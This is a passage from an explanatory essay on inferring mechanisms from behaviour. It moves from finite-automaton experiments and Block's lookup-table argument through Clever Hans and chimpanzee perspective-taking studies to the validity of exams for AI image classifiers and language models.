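The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* distinguishes experiments in which all the inputs are fixed in advance from those in which each input depends on earlier outputs. The second kind can't distinguish the machine with the counter from the original either, because both give the same outputs and the experimenter would therefore choose the same inputs for both. Using several copies of the machine or resetting it between tests doesn't help, since the counter only has to run for longer than the longest test. According to the entry,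 no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, although a great many of these machines can still be identified.

Knowing an upper limit on the machine's number of states can rule out the counter, which may need more states than the limit allows. With such a limit, and with enough copies of the machine or a way to reset it, experiments can identify the machine, though they can't distinguish it from others that behave the same way.

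### Equivalent states and the smallest machine

Two states of a machine are equivalent if every sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both. Here is a lamp with one button and three states:

| State | Lamp | State after a press |
|---|---|---|
| A | off | B |
| B | on | C |
| C | off | B |

To find equivalent states, we first group the states by whether the lamp is on or off, which puts A and C together and B on its own. Then we check whether a press sends A and C to different groups. It sends both to B, so the lamp behaves the same way whether it starts in A or C, and the two states are equivalent. Merging them gives an ordinary two-state switch that turns the lamp on and off.

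If we change one entry so that a press in state C leaves the machine in C, the lamp comes on once, goes off, and never lights again. A press then lights the lamp in state A but not in state C, so the two states are no longer equivalent, and no machine with fewer than three states would behave the same way.

Merging all the equivalent states always gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Calude and colleagues prove that this machine is unique except for the names of its states, and their construction uses only the machine's responses. They extend a technique named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode to machines that have no fixed starting state. (Researchers have since used equivalent states to test what neural networks have learned.)

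The smallest machine that reproduces a device's behaviour may look nothing like the device itself. Calude and colleagues give the example of a machine with two states that both show 0 and never change, which behaves just like a machine with one state. Someone who works out from outside that a lamp needs only two states has learned the least memory that could produce its behaviour, but not how much memory it has or whether the switch is a relay or a chip.

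A bound on size makes identification possible. If a machine has r states and no two are equivalent, then for any two states, some experiment of length r − 1 can tell them apart. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that no smaller number is always enough. The grouping procedure shows why r − 1 steps are enough, if each reading of the lamp counts as one step. The first reading sorts the states into at least two groups. As long as some group has more than one state, allowing one more step must split at least one group. If it split none, longer experiments would not split any either, and the states still grouped together would be equivalent. The number of groups therefore grows by at least one with each step until every state is alone, which takes at most r − 1 steps.

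To compare two machines with at most n states each, we can treat them as one machine with up to 2n states. If they behave differently, some experiment with 2n − 1 readings will show it. A lamp with two buttons and at most ten states needs 19 readings, with 18 presses between them. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sequences of 18 presses, and an experimenter who tries them all, resetting the lamp before each, learns everything about how it behaves. With a limit of twenty states, she would need about 275 billion sequences.

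A combination lock shows why shortcuts are hard to find. A lock with two buttons and a ten-press code needs only eleven states, one for the start and one for each correct press. But until someone enters the right one of the 1,024 possible codes, it behaves exactly like a lock that never opens.

The experimenter can't infer a bound on the machine's size from her observations, because a bigger machine always fits them too. The laws of physics limit the number of states any real device can have, but that limit is usually far too high to help. A chip with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. A useful limit has to come from somewhere else, such as a wiring diagram, the price of the parts, or a guess that the designer kept things simple.

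A test can also destroy the information the experimenter wants. For example, a box with a lamp and two buttons might start in state 1, 2 or 3. The red button lights the lamp only from state 1, and it moves the box from either 2 or 3 into the same new state. The blue button lights the lamp only from state 2, and it moves the box from either 1 or 3 into the same new state. If the box starts in state 3, the experimenter can never find that out, whichever button she presses first. With two identical boxes in the same starting state, she could find out by pressing red on one and blue on the other. Calude and colleagues report that results of this kind have suggested a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They also matter for ordinary subjects such as animals, because nobody can reset an animal that has learned from its first test.

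### Block's lookup table

A lookup table is the most extreme way to replace processing with storage. It works very well for noughts and crosses. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and only a few thousand of them can come up in a game. A notebook could list a perfect reply to each of those. An opponent couldn't tell from the moves whether a player was looking them up in the notebook or working them out.

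Chess has too many positions for a table with a reply to each one. There are an estimated 10⁴⁴ or so legal positions. Even at two bytes per reply, the table would fill about 10³¹ hard drives of 20 terabytes, which would weigh more than the Sun. Chess programs look up endings with only a few pieces and calculate most other moves.

Shannon and McCarthy, who edited the book containing Moore's paper, sketched in it a machine with a stored response to every possible input. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block worked this idea out in detail, using a table of stored replies for conversation. He used it to attack the behaviourist claim that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

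He starts from the fact that a person can type only so much in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite, although enormous. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which one of the parties always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

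1. The questioner types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The questioner types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

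He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism doesn't qualify as intelligent, not that an intelligent system has to work as we do. If Martians behaved just like us but processed information in quite different ways, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He also extends the argument to robots. A robot's camera that records pictures as black and white dots can take only a finite number of different pictures in an hour, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible sequence of them.

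Some critics reject the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, rather than the nature of its processes. But whether or not we call the table intelligent, its mechanism is different from the one in a person's head.

Block considers the objection that such a machine would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This is a combinatorial explosion, since every extra sentence multiplies the size of the table by 10¹⁵.

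Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This seems right, but someone who wants to know how an actual machine works doesn't have to consider mechanisms that couldn't exist.

### The size argument

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. As part of this defence, he calculated how long a conversation a lookup table could sustain if it filled the whole universe.

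His argument needs two parts, because a small table can hold one conversation that has already happened. He must first show that passing some tests is good evidence of being able to pass others. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, it's very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Now suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and a judge picks k of those sequences at random. The chance that the machine handles more than three-quarters of the sample is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

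So a machine that does well on the sample can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations of that length. If it works by looking up answers, it must have stored a similar share of them, and the storage it needs grows exponentially with the conversation's length.

The other part is an upper limit on storage. Shieber assumes one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which physicists doubt that anything could store information. This allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He estimates that at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres of the universe could affect a given place, which gives a total of 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous.

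Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries can cover only log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits, which he puts at about 670. He takes English to carry about one bit per letter, less than the 1.5 in the cipher calculation, which lets the table cover more letters. The limit is then about 670 letters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, a conversation would pass that limit and expose the table in less than a minute.

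This result hardly depends on the details of the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would let the table fit inside a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides, which lowers the estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

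In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he further shortened the test that a memorising machine could pass by accounting for communication time. A table spread across billions of light years could not deliver an answer within a human lifetime, so most of its storage would be useless. He concludes in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

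The size argument supports the narrowing thesis about mechanisms in one respect. A table can explain a machine that plays noughts and crosses, but not one that can talk about anything for an hour. But the argument depends on the judge being free to ask about anything. Shieber warns about demonstrations in which the questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the machine's makers have prepared for. Observers who watch only these demonstrations learn nothing about what the machine could do elsewhere, and a modest table could produce everything they see.

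Ruling out tables leaves every mechanism compact enough to build, and Block discusses several. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. It fooled people for only a short time, but Block suggests that a machine with a modest number of stored conversations and many such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. At the other extreme, he imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and replies as you would. This machine stores no conversations, so it could keep talking for a decade without more equipment. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he admits that this takes some discussion.

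One could build compactness into the definition of intelligence by requiring a system to give sensible answers without an exponential explosion. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only delay it for long enough. A well-designed table with tricks might meet the weaker requirement, while people might fail the stricter one, since our brains may also only delay the explosion. Shieber accepts that he is adding an internal condition but argues that a test of behaviour can check it, given a weak assumption about physics.

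Even a strict limit on size leaves a huge number of candidates. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of exactly 1,000 bits. Nearly all of them would do nothing useful, but we can't tell from the limit how many would hold a sensible conversation, or how much those would differ from one another.

### Anderson and mental images

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s when they argued about mental images. If someone asks how many windows your home has, you will probably picture the rooms and count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that people often confuse this experience with the picture-like representations that may or may not underlie it. Both sides of the dispute accepted that people have the experience, but they disagreed about the code in which the brain stores the information.

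Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn and others held that the brain stores images in a spatial code, rather like a picture, and words in a different code. Zenon Pylyshyn and others held that it stores both as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the window is left of the door". Both sides agreed that the states are about the room with the window, so they disagreed about mechanism, not interpretation.

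John Anderson had argued for propositions himself, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he concluded that neither side had shown the other to be wrong. To make the point, he built a deliberately crude picture theory in which images are grids of coloured dots linked to strings of words. For example, a person's memory of a chessboard might consist of several overlapping pictures, with some squares missing, the black king slightly out of place, and one picture labelled "Knight attacks king".

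Pylyshyn had objected that we can call up an image directly from a phrase like "my living room", whereas someone with a pile of raw pictures would have to search through it. Anderson's theory easily avoids this problem because its labels work as an index. He was not seriously proposing the theory, but wanted to show that the standard objections don't rule out even an outright picture theory.

His general conclusion was that nobody can test a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that work on it, because a different representation with a suitably different process can give the same predictions. Suppose one calculator stores numbers in binary and another stores them in Roman numerals. The Roman calculator could add 8 and 5 by translating VIII and V into binary, adding them as the other one does, and translating the result back into XIII. Both would display 13. This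 only works if the new code keeps every distinction that affects the answers. A calculator that stored 8 as "about 10" would get some sums wrong, and those errors would reveal the difference.

An obvious reply is that translation takes time. If the Roman calculator is always a little slower, we can tell the two apart by timing them, just as delays and errors might distinguish Stich's robot Sally from Ruth. Frederick Hayes-Roth was among those who disputed Anderson's argument, publishing a critique, *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), the same year.

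*Theories of Mental Representation*, a textbook chapter, presents 1978 timing experiments by Kosslyn and colleagues as a way to test the two views. In the best known, people memorised a map of an island and then scanned it in their minds from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were farther apart. We should expect this if they were moving their attention across something like a picture, but we would have no reason to expect it if they were using a simple list of facts about the island.

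But a defender of propositions can change the process. Suppose the brain stores the island as a chain of statements about neighbouring places and works through them one at a time. Longer distances then involve more statements and take longer. The timing results rule out a list of facts combined with a process that reaches any fact equally fast, but they don't rule out propositions altogether. Whether the revised theory is still reasonable depends on whether the chain also predicts other results or was added only to match this one.

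Anderson accepted that other considerations could narrow the choice. He thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether the brain has separate codes for pictures and words or a single abstract one. He was pessimistic about telling pictures from propositions only if there was no decisive physiological evidence. Brain recordings could help because anyone who proposes that the brain translates between codes has to say where and when this happens, and researchers can then look for the activity. Looking inside a system doesn't always leave a single answer, though. Researchers who have searched small trained neural networks for the circuit behind their behaviour have sometimes found many that fit.

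## Behavioural tests: from animals to benchmarks

Experimenters usually compare two or three explanations, rather than every mechanism that fits a record, by looking for a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Anderson's argument means that a defender can often rescue a failed explanation by changing the process it assumes, but the revised explanation makes new testable predictions. One of the clearest successes of this method involved a horse.

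### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse called Hans answered questions for visitors to a Berlin courtyard by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him with school equipment. Hans appeared to count, add, read, spell, give the day of the week for a date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. The best source on what he was really doing is *Clever Hans* by Pfungst, who tested the horse with the psychologist Carl Stumpf and others.

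Hans looked like a general system. Someone who believed the narrowing thesis about mechanisms might have argued that a trick could explain one of these skills, but only understanding could explain them all.

The obvious rival explanation was that Hans got his answers from the people around him. If so, he would fail when nobody present knew the answer, so Pfungst mixed tests of this kind with ordinary ones. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

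| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans spelled by tapping the row and column of each letter in a table. Pfungst deliberately learned the positions of only two letters, "a" and "s", and asked for the words "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". The horse got those two letters right and every other letter wrong. Hans answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly, slightly more than expected, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the days.

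These results show that Hans depended on someone who knew the answer, but they don't show how. Von Osten thought the horse could hear people speak the question inwardly, and his data supported this. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the sound, for example by covering the horse's ears, and all 28 right when he let the sound through. Pfungst repeated the tests and often got correct answers with the sound blocked. He got them just as reliably when he didn't speak the question inwardly at all. He concluded that von Osten's expectations had produced von Osten's results.

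Pfungst then tested the horse's sight with large blinders. In 102 tests, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. In 11 tests nobody could tell whether he had managed to look. Von Osten had at first allowed only small blinders, and with those more than a third of the cases were doubtful. If we count those doubtful cases as "not seen", as von Osten did, Hans was right in about 53% of the tests in which he supposedly couldn't see the questioner. Careless classification could therefore have hidden how much Hans relied on seeing the questioner.

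The cue was a tiny movement that the questioners didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked upwards, and the horse stopped. Pfungst could now make the horse give any answer he liked. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. He could also start the horse tapping without asking anything by lowering his head, which worked in 29 of 30 tries.

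This last set of tests is especially good evidence. Discomfort, for example, could have caused Hans's failures with blinders on, but it doesn't explain why he would tap out a wrong answer on demand. The cue also explained some behaviour that had looked like thought. If the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans would stop with his foot in mid-air and draw it back, and observers thought he had caught his own mistake.

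Hans's many subjects turned out to be a single task, because each ended with a person who knew the answer watching his foot. Testing him on a new subject would have taught the observers almost nothing, but they learned a great deal from showing him a single card that nobody else could see.

### Begging from someone who can see

In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to itself and others. Their question began a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand seeing. The cues in this dispute are easy to see, unlike the one everyone missed before Pfungst, but researchers disagree about how chimpanzees interpret them.

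*What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reports tests on chimpanzees aged five and six. According to *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes* (Povinelli, 2001), their group had grown up together and begged for fruit through a Plexiglas panel. Each chimpanzee faced two trainers, only one of whom could see it, and got food if it begged from that one.

The chimpanzees preferred a trainer who faced them to one who had turned his back. But they chose at random between a trainer with open eyes and one with closed eyes, and between one with his hands over his cheeks and one with his hands over his eyes. At first they did no better when one trainer had a bucket over his head and the other had a bucket on his shoulder. They improved at some of these choices during the experiments, which suggests that they were learning which cues brought food.

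Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, asked what we could have concluded if, from the very first trial, the chimpanzees had always begged from the person whose eyes they could see. They might have understood that this person could see them, or they might simply have tended, through learning or instinct, to beg from people with visible eyes. Both explanations predict a perfect score, so even a perfect score could not have shown which was correct.

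Heyes also did not treat the failures as proof that chimpanzees do not understand seeing. A chimpanzee might understand seeing but need time to realise that it mattered in this game. Or it might not bother with the hard trials, since the easy ones mixed in with them supplied plenty of fruit.

An earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues shows how an average can mislead. In the test, one trainer watched someone hide food while another had a paper bag over his head, and then each pointed to a container. The chimpanzees chose at random at the start of the 30 trials, so they probably learned during the test to ignore people with bags on their heads. Averaged over all 30 trials, though, they followed the trainer who had seen the hiding about as often as they had in training, which at first looked like evidence that they understood what he knew.

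### Competing for food

Begging from humans may not reveal what chimpanzees know about each other. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made them compete for food instead. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. The subordinate entered slightly earlier, so it had to choose a piece before it could react to what the dominant did.

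The subordinates took more of the hidden food than of the visible food. *Chimpanzee social cognition* (Call, 2001), a review of this work, describes further tests that ruled out simpler explanations one at a time. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the subordinates were not just drawn to food next to barriers. In another test, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee both watched the experimenters hide food. The experimenters then either left that dominant in place or swapped it for one that had not seen the food being hidden. The subordinates took more food after a swap, even though the doors opened and closed in the same order in both conditions.

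Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the basic test with seven chimpanzees and reached a different conclusion. Their subordinates, too, usually had the hidden piece by the end of a trial. But a subordinate could get it without knowing anything about seeing, because the dominant generally took the visible piece and left the hidden one. The subordinate's first choice is the measure that matters, and they found no preference there. In 8 of the 19 pairs the subordinate more often reached first for the visible food, in 4 for the hidden food, and in 7 for neither.

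They also criticised how Hare and colleagues had recorded first choices. After each trial, two experimenters had agreed on which way the animal seemed to be heading, without a video that anyone else could check. In the new study, a second observer scored first reaches from video and agreed with the original record about 93% of the time. Some chimpanzees in the new study tended to approach the hidden food first, but they did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view.

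The failure to replicate isn't decisive either. The replication used a smaller room and placed the two pieces of food closer together than in the original experiment. Later work found that subordinates do choose the hidden food in some contests, and that the space they compete in affects this choice. The original effect is probably real but fragile. If so, the logical problem that Heyes raised still applies to it.

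### The logical problem and the goggles test

A chimpanzee can tell that a rival sees food only from visible signs, such as open eyes, a body facing the food, and no obstacle in between. One chimpanzee could infer from these signs that the rival sees the food and will therefore take it. Another could skip the inference about seeing and expect a rival to take food whenever the same signs are present. The two chimpanzees would make the same choices in every test in which the signs are available.

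Philosophers call this the logical problem. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form general concepts of patterns in behaviour, but argue that we explain nothing more by assuming that chimpanzees also interpret those patterns in terms of mental states. They think further experiments will be unhelpful as long as the experiments depend on determining whether chimpanzees do so.

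Heyes proposed an experiment that was supposed to avoid the problem. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles, one red and one blue, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets two people, one wearing each pair. It has never seen anyone else wear the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about how others behave in them. If it treats the two people differently, it must be using its own experience of looking through the goggles.

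Chimpanzees failed versions of the test in which they had to beg from a person or follow a person's gaze. They passed one in which they competed with a person for food. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, published a more elaborate version in 2019, with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Instead of goggles they used two cloth screens that looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, and an ape close to the other could see through it. The experiment went as follows:

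1. An experimenter showed each ape food and other objects behind one of the screens. For 23 apes it was the opaque screen, and for 24 the see-through one.
2. The next day, every ape watched the same video. A man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and then went behind a screen of that kind.
3. While he was there, the costumed figure moved the object to the other box and then took it away.
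4. The man came back and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked.

An ape that had learned that the screen was opaque should think the man had missed the move and expect him to search the first box. An ape that had learned that it was see-through should think he had watched the object leave, and so have no particular expectation. Both groups saw the same video, so the man's behaviour could not explain any difference between the groups.

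Each ape's score was the time it spent looking at the first box minus the time it spent looking at the second, divided by the total. Two seconds on the first box and one on the second would give a score of one-third. The opaque group looked significantly longer at the first box than at the second (p = 0.019), while the see-through group showed no clear preference (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033).

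However, the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first and found no difference between the groups (p = 0.46). A strict correction for using two measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the difference in looking time would no longer be significant. But researchers in the field had already come to rely more on looking time, which had given more consistent results in other studies. The finding also agrees with experiments on 18-month-old children. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a related test.

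Even a perfect result would leave a version of the logical problem. The apes might have learned a physical fact, that the screen blocks the line between an eye and an object, and then applied a rule that people search where they last had a clear line to what they want. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that the apes were at least learning how the screen affected themselves and applying this to someone else, which a simple rule about behaviour doesn't explain.

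Povinelli and Vonk suggested an experiment of their own, but Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that it is open to the same criticism. She recommends that researchers give up on tests in which animals predict behaviour, and instead show chimpanzees someone behaving strangely and see whether the chimpanzees look for an explanation.

The experiments have nevertheless ruled out several explanations. A chimpanzee that merely liked food near barriers would have failed the transparent barrier test, and apes with a fixed rule about people who go behind screens should have looked at the same place in both of Kano's groups. The remaining explanations differ from each other much less than the original ones did. It is now hard to say what an animal that tracks lines of sight this flexibly would lack, apart from an idea of what seeing is like for the other animal.

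### One inner state or many separate links

Some researchers think a variety of tests can settle questions that no single test could. The argument goes back to the psychologist Neal Miller, who studied thirst in rats in the 1950s. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The rat then presses a bar for water more often, drinks more, and tolerates more quinine, a bitter substance, in its water.

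We could explain this with nine separate links, one from each cause to each effect. Or we could suppose that all three causes raise a single inner state, thirst, which produces all three effects. That takes only six links, one between thirst and each cause or effect. Psychologists call the inner state an intervening variable.

In general, n kinds of evidence and m kinds of response need n × m separate links, but only n + m if they all pass through one inner state:

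| Kinds of evidence | Kinds of response | Separate links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 40 |

The inner state saves links whenever (n − 1)(m − 1) is more than 1. For a creature with one kind of response, it adds a link. The saving grows quickly as the creature becomes more versatile, which makes this one of the better arguments for the narrowing thesis about mechanisms.

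The primatologist Andrew Whiten applied the idea to chimpanzees. As Call explains it, a chimpanzee could develop one inner state that stands for what the other animal perceives and guides all its responses, instead of learning a separate response to every kind of barrier.

But this counts in favour of the inner state only if simplicity is evidence, and Heyes denies that we can assume it is. Nobody has a good measure of which process is simpler for an animal, and even if we had one, we would need a reason to think that simple processes are more common in this part of nature. She takes this point from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Evolution often adds a new mechanism next to an old one, and a brain with billions of connections may store 25 links as easily as 10.

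Sober has also defended a more modest use of simplicity. A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the data, so a theory with fewer often predicts new data better. This gives us a reason to use the one-state theory, although a theory that predicts well can still be wrong about the mechanism.

Experimenters can also test for a single state without relying on simplicity. Suppose each link has a strength and effects multiply along a path. If thirst is a single state, and an injection of salt raises it twice as much as a meal of dry food, the salt should have twice the effect on bar-pressing, drinking and tolerance of quinine. With separate links, the salt could double one effect without changing another. If experimenters keep finding the same ratio for every response, the result is one that the single-state theory predicts and that separate links would produce only by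 coincidence. If the ratios differ, a single state can't be the whole explanation. This test assumes that effects multiply, but similar tests exist for cases where they combine less simply.

A positive result would be evidence about the mechanism but would leave its interpretation open, because a state that stood for "he can see it" would save the same number of links as one that stood for "there is a clear line from his eyes to it". Call preferred a middle position rather than Whiten's. He thought that chimpanzees have general knowledge about what others see and can use it in new situations, but that this doesn't require insight into another animal's experience of seeing.

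### When a belief explanation is earned

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses variety differently, to decide when we are justified in talking about beliefs at all. He agrees with Dennett about most things but thinks he applies the intentional stance to thermostats too easily. We could in principle explain each of an animal's movements by its chemistry, and that explanation would usually be deeper and more precise, so talk of beliefs needs a justification. Under Bennett's "unity condition", such talk is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

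He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. We don't need to say that the creature wants food or believes that food is near, because that simple rule accounts for everything it does.

Suppose an animal stalks, digs, climbs and steals in response to different sights, sounds and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions. The best description of what they share is that in each one the animal could do something to get food, and what it does tends to get it. Since we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food, we are entitled to mention food when we say what the animal wants and believes.

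Animals make mistakes, so Bennett adjusts the description to include situations that merely resemble ones in which food is available, given what the animal's senses can distinguish. If an animal pounces on a leaf that looks like a mouse, its behaviour still fits the pattern.

The same method can help decide which belief or want to ascribe. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it might want its companions to think a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. To support the first, richer claim, we would need cases where the call was unlikely to send them up a tree but still likely to make them act as if they knew about a leopard, perhaps in some quite different way.

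Clever Hans is a good test of Bennett's view. The horse's answers about sums, spelling and music seemed to have only their correctness in common, which would have justified saying that he understood. Then Pfungst found that every answer involved the same stimulus and the same movement, so on Bennett's view we have no reason to say that Hans knew any arithmetic. Hans also turned his head, moved backwards or strained against the reins when Pfungst stood somewhere new, until he could see him. These movements varied with the situation, but they all brought the questioner into view, so on the same view we have some reason to say that Hans wanted to see him.

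Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is a matter of degree, but he thinks some things, such as an ordinary thermostat, don't meet it at all. Dennett's improved thermostat would meet it much better, because many different inputs can lead it to many different actions.

His condition need not conflict with the argument for an intervening variable. A single inner state behind all the food-seeking would be a kind of unifying mechanism, but his detailed version excludes only a single kind of stimulus or movement at the edges of the system. We might expect an animal that meets the condition to have an inner state that connects many different stimuli to many different movements.

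### Exams for machines

Tests of AI systems face the same two risks as tests of animals. One is that a system can succeed for the wrong reason, as Hans did. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses was relying on a small line of text. The text named the source of the picture and appeared on many of the horse pictures in the classifier's collection. When the researchers removed it from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. Pfungst had tested Hans in much the same way, by hiding the questioner and then making the head movement on purpose.

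A system can also fail a test despite having the knowledge being tested. Chaz Firestone makes this argument in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), using an old distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is too tired to follow a long sentence still knows the grammar. The chimpanzees that begged from people with buckets on their heads may likewise have understood more about seeing than their choices suggested.

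Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to us. A classifier typically has to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't reply that the picture is meaningless. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar forced choice, the people often chose the same label as the machine. The machine's answer is therefore weaker evidence that it sees very differently from us than it first appears.

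If this reply lets us explain any failure as a problem of performance, no failure will ever count against a system's competence. The defender should have to name the constraint and show that the failure goes away without it. With the chimpanzees, for example, the defender would have to show that they choose correctly when the hard trials are the only way to get fruit.

Language models raise the problem in a new form because people often test them with exams written for humans. Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues asked when such an exam is valid in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A short exam can't check every use of a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner knows them.

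Leap years are a simple example. Some people think that every fourth year is a leap year, so they wrongly include 1900. Others have heard that years ending in 00 are never leap years, so they wrongly exclude 2000. A student who gets 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 right almost certainly knows the rule. But countless other rules also give those four answers, including one that gets 2028 wrong. Examiners don't test for such a rule because no human student follows one, but a machine might.

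Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" set as a set of questions that people would all get right only if they understood the concept. A system that answers every question in the set correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere, in a way no human would, has only "potemkin" understanding. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

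"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define a concept, and the models did this correctly 94.2% of the time. Models that gave a correct definition then had to use the concept by deciding whether something was an example of it, producing a new example, or editing a text so that it became one. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

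The paper reports an average failure score of 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of a concept, and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The first task used yes-or-no questions, and the researchers scaled its score so that guessing would give 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of answers were wrong, which is still a lot for systems that had just given correct definitions.

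The results depend on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many teachers would doubt this, because plenty of students can recite what a dominant strategy is but can't find one in a table of payoffs. If people also fail often after giving a good definition, then a definition is not a keystone, and the models' errors are less peculiar than the word "potemkin" implies.

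Some of the errors may be failures of performance in Firestone's sense. A language model receives text as chunks of letters, without the sound of the words, which puts it at a disadvantage with rhymes. That explanation is less convincing for the errors in game theory. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates can't be used to judge current systems, but the argument about what makes an exam valid doesn't depend on those rates.

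The argument is slightly too strong in making the validity of a human exam depend on whether models misunderstand things as people do. An examiner needs the machine's possible misunderstandings to be few enough and familiar enough for the questions to catch them, whether or not people share them. If engineers found that a certain kind of model tends to go wrong in a dozen strange ways, they could write a short exam to detect those.

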